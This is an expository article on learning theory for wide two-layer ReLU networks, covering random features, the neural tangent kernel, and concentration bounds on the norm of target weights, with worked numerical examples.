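# Two-layer networks trained from random weights: how concentration of the initial weights bounds the norm of target weights, and what the bound says about learnability

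## What do these analyses try to prove, and in what terms?

A two-layer neural network passes a list of numbers through a row of simple units, called neurons, and outputs a weighted sum of their results. Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples, usually by starting from random weights and repeatedly moving them in the direction that lowers the error on those examples. This works well in practice, but it is hard to prove that it should. The error, as a function of the weights, has many valleys, and training could end in one where the error is still high. A network with more weights than examples can also memorise them, in which case a low error on them is no evidence that it will do well on new inputs.

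Since about 2017, a line of theoretical papers has supplied proofs for very wide networks, which have a great many neurons. The output of such a network can change a lot even when each neuron moves only slightly from its random start. As long as the neurons stay close to where they began, the network is nearly a linear model, and statisticians have understood linear models for decades. The proof must then show that this linear model can represent the target function, the one the network should learn, using weights with a small total size, or norm. The bound on this norm determines how many neurons, training steps and examples the guarantee requires.

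The guarantees tend to have the same form. Given an error level ε and a failure probability δ, a network that is wide enough and trains for long enough on enough examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights and the random sample of examples, misclassify at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Such a theorem is more useful when these requirements are small, and one that needed a width exponential in the number of input coordinates would be of little use. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) requires a width that grows only with logarithms of the number of examples, 1/ε and 1/δ, though it also grows polynomially with a measure of how hard the task is.

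### The network and its training

Write d for the number of input coordinates (the dimension), m for the number of hidden neurons (the width) and n for the number of training examples. The network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s σ(w_s·x), with s running from 1 to m.

Here w_s is the list of d hidden weights of neuron s, and w_s·x is their inner product with the input, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The neuron's output weight is a_s. The activation σ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Inputs have length 1. At the start, every hidden weight is drawn independently from the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every a_s is +1 or −1 with equal chance.

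The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a moderate size whatever the width m. For an input x of length 1, w_s·x is a standard Gaussian, so the squared output of a ReLU neuron averages 1/2. The random signs make the m terms partly cancel, so their sum has variance m/2, and dividing the sum by √m reduces the variance to 1/2. The initial output at a typical input is therefore about 0.7 in size. Ji and Telgarsky bound the initial outputs at all training inputs at once. With 1,000 inputs and at least a few hundred neurons, no initial output exceeds about 5.1 in size, with probability at least 0.99.

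The same factor explains why the weights hardly need to move. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, each neuron's weight vector starts with a length of about √100 = 10. Suppose every weight vector shifts by 0.01, a thousandth of its length, towards an input x if the neuron's output weight is +1 and away from x if it is −1. About half the neurons are active on x, and each of those changes the output by 0.01/√m = 0.0001. These 5,000 changes all have the same sign, so together they move the output by about 0.5. That is nearly as much as the output's original size, because the contributions of the random initial weights mostly cancel.

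Some papers scale the network differently. *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) omits the factor 1/√m and gives the initial hidden weights variance 1/m. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so pulling 1/√m out of every neuron recovers the formula above. A neuron that moves by a distance r in that paper's units moves by √m·r in the units used here. Norms from papers with different scalings can be compared only after this conversion.

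Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the examples. For numerical targets, the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² is common. For two classes with labels y = ±1, Ji and Telgarsky use the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It is about 0.69 when the output is 0, about 0.05 when the output is 3 with the correct sign, and about 3.05 when the output is 3 with the wrong sign. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the average loss with respect to each weight, then subtracts that derivative times the step size η from the weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with one example, or a small batch, at a time.

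The derivative of the output with respect to one neuron's hidden weights is

(1/√m) a_s 1[w_s·x > 0] x,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Its length is at most 1/√m. With the logistic loss, then, one step moves any neuron by at most η/√m, which is 0.01 for m = 10,000 and η = 1. Many of the proofs train only the hidden weights and leave each a_s at its initial sign.

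### Two linear models inside the network

Suppose one does the opposite, keeping the hidden weights at their random values and training only the output weights. The neurons' outputs at a given input are then fixed numbers, and the network is a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = Σ a_s φ_s(x), with φ_s(x) = σ(w_s(0)·x)/√m,

where w_s(0) is the initial weight vector. This is the random-features model. It is linear in the trained weights a_s, though still a curved function of x. Linearity makes the loss convex, shaped like a bowl, so that gradient descent with a small enough step cannot get stuck in a poor valley. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, point out that this problem is convex and smooth while training the hidden weights is neither, and that the two procedures learn different functions even when both reach zero error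 on the examples.

The hidden weights lead to another linear model, by way of an identity. For every number z, ReLU(z) = z·1[z > 0]: for z = 3 this reads 3 = 3·1, and for z = −2 it reads 0 = −2·0. The network is therefore

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s 1[w_s·x > 0] (w_s·x).

The weights w_s occur twice, once inside the on/off switch and once in the inner product. Freeze the switch at its initial setting, replacing 1[w_s·x > 0] with 1[w_s(0)·x > 0], and what remains is linear in the hidden weights. Its features are the m·d numbers a_s 1[w_s(0)·x > 0] x_j/√m, one for each neuron s and coordinate j. These are the derivatives of the output at the initial weights, hence the name tangent features. The frozen network coincides with the first-order Taylor expansion of f around the initial weights W(0),

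f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W(0)) + ⟨∇f(x; W(0)), W − W(0)⟩,

in which the angle brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the products.

The accuracy of the frozen version depends on how many switches flip during training. A neuron's switch at x can flip only if the neuron moves at least |w_s(0)·x|, its initial distance from the switching point. This distance is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, which is below 0.01 with probability of about 0.008. If no neuron moves farther than 0.01, only about 80 in 10,000 neurons can flip at a given input. Each neuron moves less in a wider network, so a smaller share of switches flips.

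Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, sort the literature along these lines. Papers that fix the output weights and train the hidden ones analyse the frozen-switch model. Papers that train every layer, with a step size and step count that keep the hidden weights near their initial values, analyse random features. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call this setting by its current name, the "lazy" regime, in which the features change little during training.

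### Kernels and norms

A kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how similar their features are, and here it is an average over random neurons. For random features,

K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

where E denotes the average over a Gaussian weight vector w. For tangent features the average simplifies to

K(x, x′) = (x·x′) · P[w·x > 0 and w·x′ > 0],

the inner product of the inputs times the probability that a random neuron is active on both. That probability is 1/2 for identical inputs and falls in a straight line to 0 as the angle between them grows to 180 degrees. At 60 degrees the inner product is 0.5 and the probability 1/3, so the kernel is about 0.167. A real network replaces the probability with a count. Among 10,000 random neurons about 3,333 are active on both inputs, give or take 50, and the finite network's kernel lands within a few thousandths of the limit. This limit,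 applied to tangent features, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

*SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) defines a kernel as a function K of two inputs for which the sum Σ b_i b_j K(x_i, x_j) is never negative, for any finite set of inputs x_1, …, x_r and any numbers b_i. An average over neurons meets this condition because, for random features, the sum equals E[(Σ b_i σ(w·x_i))²], the average of a square.

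The proofs measure weights in several ways. For a vector such as the output weights, they use the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, so (3, 4) has norm 5. Changes in the hidden weights form a matrix with one row per neuron. For example, three neurons might have rows (2, 0), (0, −2) and (0.6, 0.8), with lengths 2, 2 and 1. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is then √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The per-neuron bound, also known as the (2,∞) norm, is the length of the longest row, here 2. For m neurons, the Frobenius norm is at most √m times the per-neuron bound. If each of 10,000 neurons moves by 0.01, the Frobenius norm of the change is 1. Frobenius norms enter the bounds on training time and examples, while the longest row limits how many switches can flip.

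The kernel norm extends this to infinitely many neurons. An infinite network replaces the list of output weights with a function c(w) that gives a weight to every possible neuron, and it computes f(x) = E[c(w) σ(w·x)]. Many choices of c can produce the same f. The kernel norm of f is the smallest value of √E[c(w)²] among them, or infinite if no c produces f. *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation* (2025) gives the general result behind this definition, that the functions produced by some c with finite E[c(w)²] are exactly those in the kernel's Hilbert space (a space of functions with lengths and angles).

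For tangent features, c becomes a vector-valued function v(w), and f(x) = E[(v(w)·x) 1[w·x > 0]]. For example, choosing v(w) = 2u for every w, where u is a fixed vector, gives the linear target f(x) = u·x, because half of all neurons are active on any x. The kernel norm of this function is at most twice the length of u. Ji and Telgarsky require more than a finite average. Their v has length at most 1 for every w, which gives them a per-neuron bound as well as a Frobenius bound.

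The analyses also measure the difficulty of a classification task in these terms. A task has margin γ if some v of length at most 1 puts every training example on the correct side by at least γ, meaning that y·E[(v(w)·x) 1[w·x > 0]] ≥ γ for each example. When γ is small, separating the classes clearly takes large weights.

### Averages of random neurons

An infinite average is of no use to a finite network unless m random neurons come close to it. Concentration inequalities bound the chance that they do not. A standard one is Hoeffding's inequality. If X_1, …, X_m are independent and all lie in [−1, 1], then the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

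exp(−m t²/2).

This controls the network at one input, and the proofs need all n training inputs at once. The union bound handles that: the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances. With n inputs the total is at most n·exp(−m t²/2). Set this equal to δ and solve for t:

t = √(2 ln(n/δ)/m).

For m = 10,000 neurons, n = 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, ln(n/δ) is 11.5 and t is about 0.048. So with probability at least 0.99, none of the 1,000 averages errs by more than 0.048 in the direction that would hurt the proof. Bounding the error in both directions with the same probability raises t only to 0.049.

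The deviation grows slowly with the number of inputs, which enters only through a logarithm. It would be 0.030 for a single input and 0.061 for a million. Halving the deviation, however, takes four times as many neurons.

Hoeffding's inequality needs independent terms with a bounded range. The initial neurons are independent because their weights are drawn independently, but training makes them dependent, since they all respond to the same examples. The inequality therefore applies to the network at initialisation, and a proof has to extend its conclusion to the trained network by showing that the weights have not moved far. The inputs must also be independent of the initial weights, because someone who saw the weights first could look for an input on which the average is unusually bad.

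### Where the method came from

Yehudai and Shamir trace random features back to the random connections in Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine of the 1950s. The modern theory began with a computing problem. Kernel methods of the time used a table of kernel values for every pair of examples, which has about 270 billion entries for 522,000 examples. In 2007 Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the kernel with an average over a modest number of random features and used Hoeffding's inequality to show that the average is accurate. On a forest-cover data set of 522,000 examples, one version of their method reached 2.2 percent test error in 25 minutes, while an exact kernel classifier took 44 hours to reach the same error.

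A year later, in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi and Recht (2008) dropped the kernel as a starting point. They draw the neurons at random from any chosen distribution, fit the output weights by convex optimisation, and compare the result with the best function in a certain class. With n examples and m neurons, the excess error is at most of order C(1/√n + 1/√m), up to factors that depend on the loss and δ. C limits the weight that a function in the class may put on a neuron, relative to how likely the random draw is to produce that neuron. In tests on three classification problems, the random method needed more neurons than AdaBoost, which selects its units one by one, but reached nearly the same accuracy in a tenth to a thousandth of the time.

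Neither paper concerns the training of hidden weights. Daniely showed that ordinary SGD on all the weights of a randomly initialized network does nearly as well as the best function in the kernel's space, with width and step count polynomial in that function's kernel norm. The result also covers networks with more than two layers. Daniely acknowledged that the guarantee is quantitatively weak. For a two-layer ReLU network with as many neurons as input coordinates, the functions it covers have a capacity (roughly the number of examples needed to learn them) that grows like the cube root of the width, while the capacity of all the functions the network can express grows like the square of the width. At a width of 1,000, these capacities are about 10 and a million, up to constant factors.

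Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) brought tangent features into these analyses in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved for smooth activations that, as the width goes to infinity, the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function by the law of large numbers and stays there throughout training. Their kernel also includes the output weights' contribution. They do not say how wide a real network has to be for this to hold approximately.

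Two papers from later that year treat finite ReLU networks. Li and Liang considered data in well-separated clusters and proved that SGD learns to classify new inputs, because most switches never flip and the true gradient stays close to that of a network with frozen switches. Du and colleagues used the squared loss and tracked the vector u of the network's predictions on the n training examples, instead of its weights. This vector obeys du/dt = H(y − u), where y is the vector of targets and H is the n-by-n matrix of tangent-kernel values at the current weights. If H stays close to its infinite-width limit, and the limit's smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive, the squared training error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t). They proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Their concentration arguments use only Hoeffding's inequality and Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative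 quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Their theorem covers only the training examples, so it holds even for random labels and gives no bound on errors at new inputs.

### The steps of a proof

Proofs in this tradition usually bound the error on new inputs in four steps. The first is to find, for an infinite network, a function c(w) or v(w) whose average over Gaussian neurons equals the target function, or at least separates the classes with some margin, and to bound the size of c or v. The whole proof depends on this step, because no later step can reduce a large norm.

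The proof then turns to the m neurons actually drawn at random. Each takes its target weight from c or v, scaled by 1/√m, and Hoeffding's inequality or a similar one shows that the finite sum is close to the infinite average. In Ji and Telgarsky's version, the margin falls from γ to no less than γ − √(2 ln(n/δ)/m), which is γ − 0.048 with the numbers above. This loss is negligible if γ is 0.5, but if γ is 0.04 the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a positive margin.

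The first two steps show that target weights exist, but they involve no training. The third step shows that gradient descent reaches nearly as low a loss as the target weights, without being given them or having to find them, for as long as the network stays close to its linear approximation. Yehudai and Shamir prove a version in which SGD comes within ε of the loss of any target output weights of Euclidean norm at most C, after 4C²/ε² steps, if the network is wide enough. For C = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 40,000 steps, and doubling C makes it 160,000.

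The last step is to bound the error on new inputs. A linear model with small weights cannot fit arbitrary labels on many examples, so a good fit is evidence that the model will also do well on new inputs. Daniely quotes the standard result for kernels that SGD needs (LM/ε)² examples to come within ε of the loss of the best function of kernel norm at most M, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. With L = 1, M = 10 and ε = 0.1, this gives 10,000 examples. The number of input coordinates, d, affects this count only through M. For some functions M stays small as d grows, but for others, such as a single ReLU neuron with large weights, the random-features argument fails because the norm or the width it needs grows exponentially with d.

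## How does a random draw of hidden weights yield small output weights for a target function?

In the random-features model, the target weights are m output weights a_1, …, a_m for which (1/√m) Σ a_s σ(w_s·x) comes close to a target function f(x). They follow directly from writing f as an infinite network, also called an integral representation. With g for the weight function, as in most papers on random features, it reads

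f(x) = E_w[g(w) σ(w·x)],

where w follows the distribution of the initial hidden weights. The representation remains a standard tool. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026), for instance, contains a lemma that writes certain polynomials exactly as averages of Gaussian ReLU neurons.

The m neurons of a real network are m independent draws from the same distribution, so the average of g(w_s)σ(w_s·x) over these neurons estimates f(x). This average has the form of the network if each output weight is a_s = g(w_s)/√m:

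(1/m) Σ g(w_s) σ(w_s·x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s σ(w_s·x).

The squared norm of these output weights is (1/m) Σ g(w_s)², which is again an average over random neurons and approaches E[g(w)²] as the width grows. The norm is therefore about the root mean square of g for any large width. With 100 times as many neurons, each output weight is a tenth as large, so the sum of their squares stays about the same.

Papers that omit the factor 1/√m write the network as Σ u_s σ(w_s·x), with weights u_s = g(w_s)/m. If |g| never exceeds C, each weight is at most C/m in size, and the norm of u is at most C/√m. For C = 10 and m = 10,000, these bounds are 0.001 and 0.1. When the factor is kept, the bounds for the same network are 0.1 and 10. The norm of u shrinks with the width only because u includes the factor 1/√m, and multiplying by √m gives the norm of a.

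Fitted weights can follow the same pattern. Rahimi and Recht fitted unscaled output weights 500 times on the Adult data set, varying the number m of random features and placing no limit on the weights. The largest weight fell roughly in proportion to 1/m.

### From one input to all inputs

Yehudai and Shamir draw each hidden weight vector uniformly from a cube whose coordinates run from −1/√d to 1/√d, so no vector is longer than 1. For an input of length at most 1, a ReLU neuron then outputs a number between 0 and 1. If |g| ≤ C, every term g(w_s)σ(w_s·x) lies between −C and C. Write f̂ for the finite network. Hoeffding's inequality gives, at a single input x,

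P(|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−m t²/(2C²)).

For m = 10,000, the error at x is thus below 0.033 times C with probability at least 0.99.

The union bound extends this to a finite list of training inputs, but there are infinitely many possible new inputs. The alternative is to treat the largest error over all inputs as one random number,

D = max over x of |f̂(x) − f(x)|,

which depends on the m independent weight vectors. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any such quantity. If replacing one of the m draws never changes D by more than b, then D exceeds its own mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(m b²)). Replacing one neuron changes f̂(x) by at most 2C/m at every x, so b = 2C/m and the probability is at most exp(−m t²/(2C²)). This is the same exponent as for a single input.

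What remains is to bound the mean of D. Give each neuron an independent random sign ξ_s, +1 or −1 with equal chance. A standard argument shows that the mean of D is at most twice the mean of

max over x of |(1/m) Σ ξ_s g(w_s) σ(w_s·x)|.

This mean is a Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely some member of a family of functions can match random noise. Usually the family contains the functions that a model can compute, and each training example is assigned a noise value. Here each neuron is assigned a noise value instead, and each input x defines one function of the neuron.

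For the ReLU, the function z ↦ g(w_s)σ(z) passes through zero and has slope at most C. A contraction inequality lets one replace it with Cz, at the price of a factor 2 because of the absolute value. The mean of D is then at most

(4C/m) · E[max over x of |Σ ξ_s w_s·x|] = (4C/m) · E‖Σ ξ_s w_s‖ ≤ (4C/m) · √m = 4C/√m.

The equality holds because the worst input of length 1 points along the sum of the signed weight vectors. The inequality holds because m vectors of length at most 1 partly cancel when given random signs, so their sum typically has length at most √m, whatever the dimension d.

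Together the two parts give Theorem 3.3 of Yehudai and Shamir. For an activation of slope at most L (1 for the ReLU), with probability at least 1 − δ there are output weights of size at most C/√m each for which the error at every input is at most

(LC/√m) · (4 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For C = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.070, about twice the bound for a single input. For C = 10 and the same δ, reaching an error of 0.1 requires about 495,000 neurons. Yehudai and Shamir apply the theorem to polynomials, for which C grows steeply with the degree. Their training theorem then uses the resulting weights as the target.

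Eleven years earlier, Rahimi and Recht had proved a similar bound for the typical input instead of the worst one. For features of size at most 1, the root mean square error over any distribution of inputs is at most

(C/√m) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

Rahimi and Recht treat each neuron's contribution, g(w_s)σ(w_s·x) as a function of x, as a vector of length at most C in a Hilbert space. The mean of m such independent vectors is, on average, within C/√m of its expected value, and McDiarmid's inequality supplies the bound's other term. With C = 10 and m = 10,000 the bound is 0.40, compared with 0.70 for the worst input. It holds for one target function chosen before the draw, so, as they note, it does not conflict with known lower bounds on approximating every function of a class with one fixed set of features.

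### A linear target

The simplest example is f(x) = β·x with ReLU neurons and Gaussian hidden weights, for which g(w) = 2β·w works. To check this, take an input x of length 1, so that z = w·x is a standard Gaussian. Then β·w equals (β·x)z plus a term that is independent of z and has mean 0. That term contributes nothing to the average, which leaves

E[2(β·w)σ(w·x)] = 2(β·x) E[zσ(z)] = 2(β·x) · ½ = β·x.

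The variance of β·w is ‖β‖², so the root mean square of g is 2‖β‖. For β of length 1 and m = 10,000, the norm of the output weights is 2.00, give or take 0.014. A typical output weight is about 0.02 in size, and the largest is about 0.08.

No other choice of g gives a smaller norm. Suppose g + r also represents β·x. Then E[r(w)σ(w·x)] = 0 for every x, including x = β and x = −β. Since g(w) = 2β·w = 2σ(β·w) − 2σ(−β·w), it follows that E[r(w)g(w)] = 0. The mean square of g + r is therefore 4‖β‖² + E[r(w)²], which is at least 4‖β‖², so the kernel norm of β·x is exactly 2‖β‖. With the identity in place of the ReLU, g(w) = β·w would represent β·x and the norm would be ‖β‖, half as large.

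*On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun, Gilbert and Tewari, 2019) draws the hidden weights from the unit sphere instead of a Gaussian, and treats the bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) as an extra coordinate. For a linear target whose coefficient vector β has length 1, it bounds the norm of the output weights by √(2π(d+1)). Gaussian weight vectors in d + 1 coordinates are about √(d+1) times as long as unit vectors, so the output weights can be smaller by that factor. The bound for Gaussian weights is then √(2π), or about 2.5, which is close to the exact value of 2.

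The error of the sampled network depends on the direction of the input. Let β have length 1. At x = β, each neuron contributes 2z² if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This contribution has mean 1 and mean square 4 · 3/2 = 6, so its variance is 5 and the standard error of the average over m neurons is √(5/m). At an x orthogonal to β, each neuron contributes 2yσ(z), where y = β·w is independent of z. The mean is 0 and the variance is 4 · 1 · ½ = 2, so the standard error is √(2/m). With 10,000 neurons, the two standard errors are 0.022 and 0.014.

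Neither figure depends on d, but the error at the worst input does. A ReLU is the sum of a linear part and an absolute-value part, σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, so the linear part of the sampled network is x·β̂, with β̂ = (1/m) Σ (β·w_s) w_s. The expected squared distance between β̂ and β is (d+1)/m, so for d = 100 and m = 10,000 the distance is about 0.1. At the input that points along β̂ − β and at its opposite, the errors of the linear part have opposite signs, while the absolute-value part is the same. The total error at one of the two inputs is therefore at least about 0.1, more than four times the standard error at x = β.

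In Theorem 3.3 the dimension enters through C. With hidden weights from the small cube, the linear target needs g(w) = 6d β·w. If β points along a diagonal of the cube, g reaches 6d, which is 600 for d = 100, and the theorem then requires about 1.8 billion neurons to guarantee an error of 0.1 everywhere. The root mean square of this g is only about 35, which again becomes 2 when converted to Gaussian hidden weights. The theorem is loose here because it uses the maximum of g, which few neurons approach.

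### When g is small only on average

*A duality framework for analyzing random feature and two-layer neural networks* (2023) organizes the possible assumptions on g into nested function spaces, indexed by a number p. The smallest space, p = ∞, requires g to be bounded, as both theorems above do. The kernel norm corresponds to p = 2, which requires only that the average of g² be finite. For Gaussian weights, g(w) = 2β·w meets the p = 2 condition but is unbounded.

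Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, analyzes the case where only the mean square of g is bounded. The expected squared norm of the sampled output weights is still exactly E[g(w)²]. If every neuron's output has a mean square of at most 1 over the inputs, the expected mean squared error is at most E[g(w)²]/m. For a g with root mean square 10 and m = 10,000, the expected root-mean-square error is thus at most 0.1.

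These results hold on average over draws, but a single draw can do much worse. Suppose g equals 1,000 on a region that a random neuron hits with probability 1/10,000, and 0 elsewhere. Its root mean square is 10. In 37 percent of draws, a network of 10,000 neurons has none in the region, so all its output weights are 0. By Markov's inequality, the mean squared error is at most 1/δ times its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, this raises the bound on the root mean square error from 0.1 to 1.0, compared with 0.40 when |g| never exceeds 10.

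The linear target is easier to handle because the Gaussian distribution has thin tails. For β of length 1, the largest value of |2β·w| among 10,000 neurons is about 8. A proof can truncate g slightly above that value, or use a concentration inequality for thin-tailed terms, such as Bernstein's, and the bound worsens only by logarithmic factors.

### Better weights and better neurons

The choice a_s = g(w_s)/√m sets each output weight without regard to the other neurons in the draw, so its error is larger than necessary. For the linear target with identity activation, the sampled weights again produce β̂ instead of β, with an error of about 0.1 in the worst direction when d = 100 and m = 10,000. But any d random weight vectors span the whole space, so least squares finds output weights that reproduce β·x exactly. Their squared norm is about m/(m − d − 1) = 1.01, compared with 1 for the infinite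 network.

With too few neurons, no choice of output weights can fit a linear target well. Yehudai and Shamir proved that with m ≤ d/2 random linear features and Gaussian inputs, the mean squared error for a β of length 1 is at least 1/4 whatever the output weights, except with probability exponentially small in d. This is because much of β lies outside the span of the random vectors. ReLU neurons have the same limitation, because when the inputs are symmetric about zero, only the linear term in ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 helps to represent a linear function.

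The other improvement is to draw the neurons from a better distribution. If a new distribution multiplies the probability density of drawing neuron w by q(w), dividing that neuron's weight by q(w) leaves the average unchanged. In the earlier example, drawing half the neurons from the rare region would almost eliminate the chance of missing it and reduce the weight function there from 1,000 to 0.2. But this requires knowing where g is large, and therefore knowing something about the target.

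Bach found a distribution that serves all functions of kernel norm at most 1 at once. He multiplies each neuron's output by 1/√q(w), which leaves the kernel, and therefore every kernel norm, as it was. He then draws neurons in proportion to their leverage scores. A neuron's leverage score is high if its output, as a function of the input, is hard to build from the outputs of other neurons. To define it, let Σ be the operator that averages a function against the kernel over the inputs, with eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ …, and let λ set the error to aim for. The score is then the inner product of σ(w·x) with (Σ + λI)⁻¹σ(w·x), where I is the identity operator. With this distribution,

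m ≥ 5 d(λ) ln(16 d(λ)/δ), where d(λ) = Σ μ_i/(μ_i + λ),

neurons are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function of kernel norm at most 1 then has an approximation with mean squared error at most 4λ and output weights of norm at most 2. The quantity d(λ), the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and λ = 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02. The degrees of freedom d(λ) are then about 157, and with δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 9,700 neurons. With the original distribution, the largest leverage score replaces d(λ) in the formula. If all neurons have the same mean square output, that score is at most about 16,400, which gives 1.4 million neurons. Bach proved a lower bound that matches his formula up to constants and logarithms, so no other distribution can do much better than the one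 his formula assumes.

Sun and colleagues apply the version without reweighting to random ReLUs with weights from the unit sphere. For inputs of length at most 1, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, one draw of about 56,000 neurons is enough to approximate all functions of kernel norm at most 1, again with output weights of norm at most 2. Rahimi and Recht's bound requires only about 3,300 neurons for a single target fixed in advance with |g| ≤ 1.

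Using fewer features also reduces the computation needed for learning. Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2018), in *But How Does It Work in Theory?*, extended the leverage-score result to classifiers, assuming low label noise and a target classifier with a finite kernel norm. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like 1/i², about √n well-chosen features are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for an excess error of order 1/√n on n examples. For a million examples, that means on the order of a thousand features. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (2025) similarly uses leverage scores to reach low test error with fewer features, in a model that also learns its activation functions.

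The scores are hard to use in practice. They depend on λ, so reaching a smaller error can require a new draw, and computing them exactly requires the full operator Σ. Bach suggests drawing N candidate neurons from the original distribution, computing approximate scores in time of order N³, and resampling from the candidates.

For a standard network, reweighting may also give no improvement. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, every direction has the same score by symmetry, and a Gaussian draw already picks all directions equally often. The decay of the eigenvalues then limits how fast the error can fall. Bach calculates that the i-th eigenvalue of the ReLU kernel falls like i^(−(d+2)/(d−1)). Up to logarithms, the mean squared error with the best output weights falls at the same rate in the width m, which is m^(−1.75) for d = 5 but only m^(−1.03) for d = 100. Plain sampling already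 achieves 1/m, so neither refinement improves the rate by much in high dimension.

*Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) extends Bach's analysis to ReLU networks in which some hidden neurons stay at random values and the rest can train. In its bound, a badly matched initial distribution divides the effective width by a mismatch constant κ. For d = 5 and an initialisation ten times wider than the best one, κ is about 68, so 10,000 fixed neurons are equivalent to about 150 well-placed ones. If 4.1 percent of the neurons can train, the bound falls 90 percent of the way to its value for a fully trainable network. The proof assumes that training places the trainable neurons as well as a leverage-score draw would, which gradient descent does not guarantee. In the paper's experiments, though, the training error also fell steeply with the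 first few trainable neurons and then levelled off.

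## How far must the hidden weights move to represent a target function?

If training changes only the output weights, the target weights are a list of m numbers. If it changes the hidden weights and leaves each output weight a_s at its random sign, the target weights are a list of m displacements, one vector u_s for each neuron, which the proof adds to the neuron's initial weight vector w_s. (In this section w_s always means the initial vector.) With the switches frozen at their initial settings, the displacements change the output at x by

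(1/√m) Σ a_s 1[w_s·x > 0] (u_s·x),

and the proof has to choose them so that this sum comes close to the target function.

### Displacement maps

The starting point is the infinite network over tangent features:

f(x) = E[(v(w)·x) 1[w·x > 0]].

The function v is a displacement map. It gives, for every possible initial weight vector w, the direction in which w should move and how far. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019), in *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation*, call it a transport mapping. Given such a map, Ji and Telgarsky displace neuron s by

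u_s = a_s v(w_s)/√m.

In the sum above, each sign a_s then occurs twice and cancels, because a_s² = 1, and the two factors 1/√m combine into 1/m. What remains is

(1/m) Σ (v(w_s)·x) 1[w_s·x > 0],

an average of m independent terms, each with expected value f(x).

The length of u_s is the length of v(w_s) divided by √m. The squared Frobenius norm of the whole change is (1/m) Σ ‖v(w_s)‖², which approaches E[‖v(w)‖²] as the width grows. If v(w) is never longer than 1, no neuron moves farther than 1/√m and the Frobenius norm is at most 1, however wide the network. With 100 times as many neurons, each moves a tenth as far and has a tenth of the influence on the output. Each neuron's contribution is therefore a hundredth as large, and the total stays the same because there are 100 times as many.

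Spreading the change across many neurons also keeps the Frobenius norm small. Suppose the output at a single input x has to rise by 1, and k active neurons contribute equally. Each must move by √m/k, so the Frobenius norm of the change is √(m/k). For m = 10,000, a single neuron would have to move by 100, which is ten times its initial length if d = 100. If all of the roughly 5,000 active neurons contribute, each moves by 0.02 and the norm is 1.4.

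Jacot and colleagues found these vanishing movements somewhat counterintuitive, since people generally assume that hidden layers learn good representations of the data during training. They argued that the growing number of neurons makes up for the shrinking change in each, so the collective effect stays significant.

### The linear target with trained hidden weights

The constant map v(w) = 2β represents f(x) = β·x. Each neuron's weight vector moves by 2‖β‖/√m, in the direction of β if its output weight is +1 and in the opposite direction if it is −1. The Frobenius norm of the total weight change is therefore exactly 2‖β‖.

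No map that represents β·x has a smaller norm than the constant map 2β. Suppose that 2β + r(w) also represents β·x. Then E[(r(w)·x) 1[w·x > 0]] = 0 for every x. Setting x = β shows that r(w)·β averages to zero over the neurons with w·β > 0, and setting x = −β shows the same for those with w·β < 0, so E[r(w)·β] = 0. The mean square of the map is therefore 4‖β‖² + E[‖r(w)‖²], which is at least 4‖β‖². The kernel norm of a linear function is thus 2‖β‖ for tangent features, the same as for random features.

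In the finite network, the average is 2(β·x) times the fraction of neurons that are active on x. The only sampling error is the difference between this fraction and one half. The fraction has a standard error of 1/(2√m), so the output has a standard error of |β·x|/√m. For β of length 1 and m = 10,000, that is 0.01 at x = β and zero at any x orthogonal to β. With random features, the corresponding figures were 0.022 at x = β and 0.014 at orthogonal x. The table shows how the figures change with the width.

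| Width m | Movement of each neuron | Frobenius norm | Switches that flip at x = β | Standard error at x = β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 (8%) | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 | 80 (0.8%) | 0.01 |
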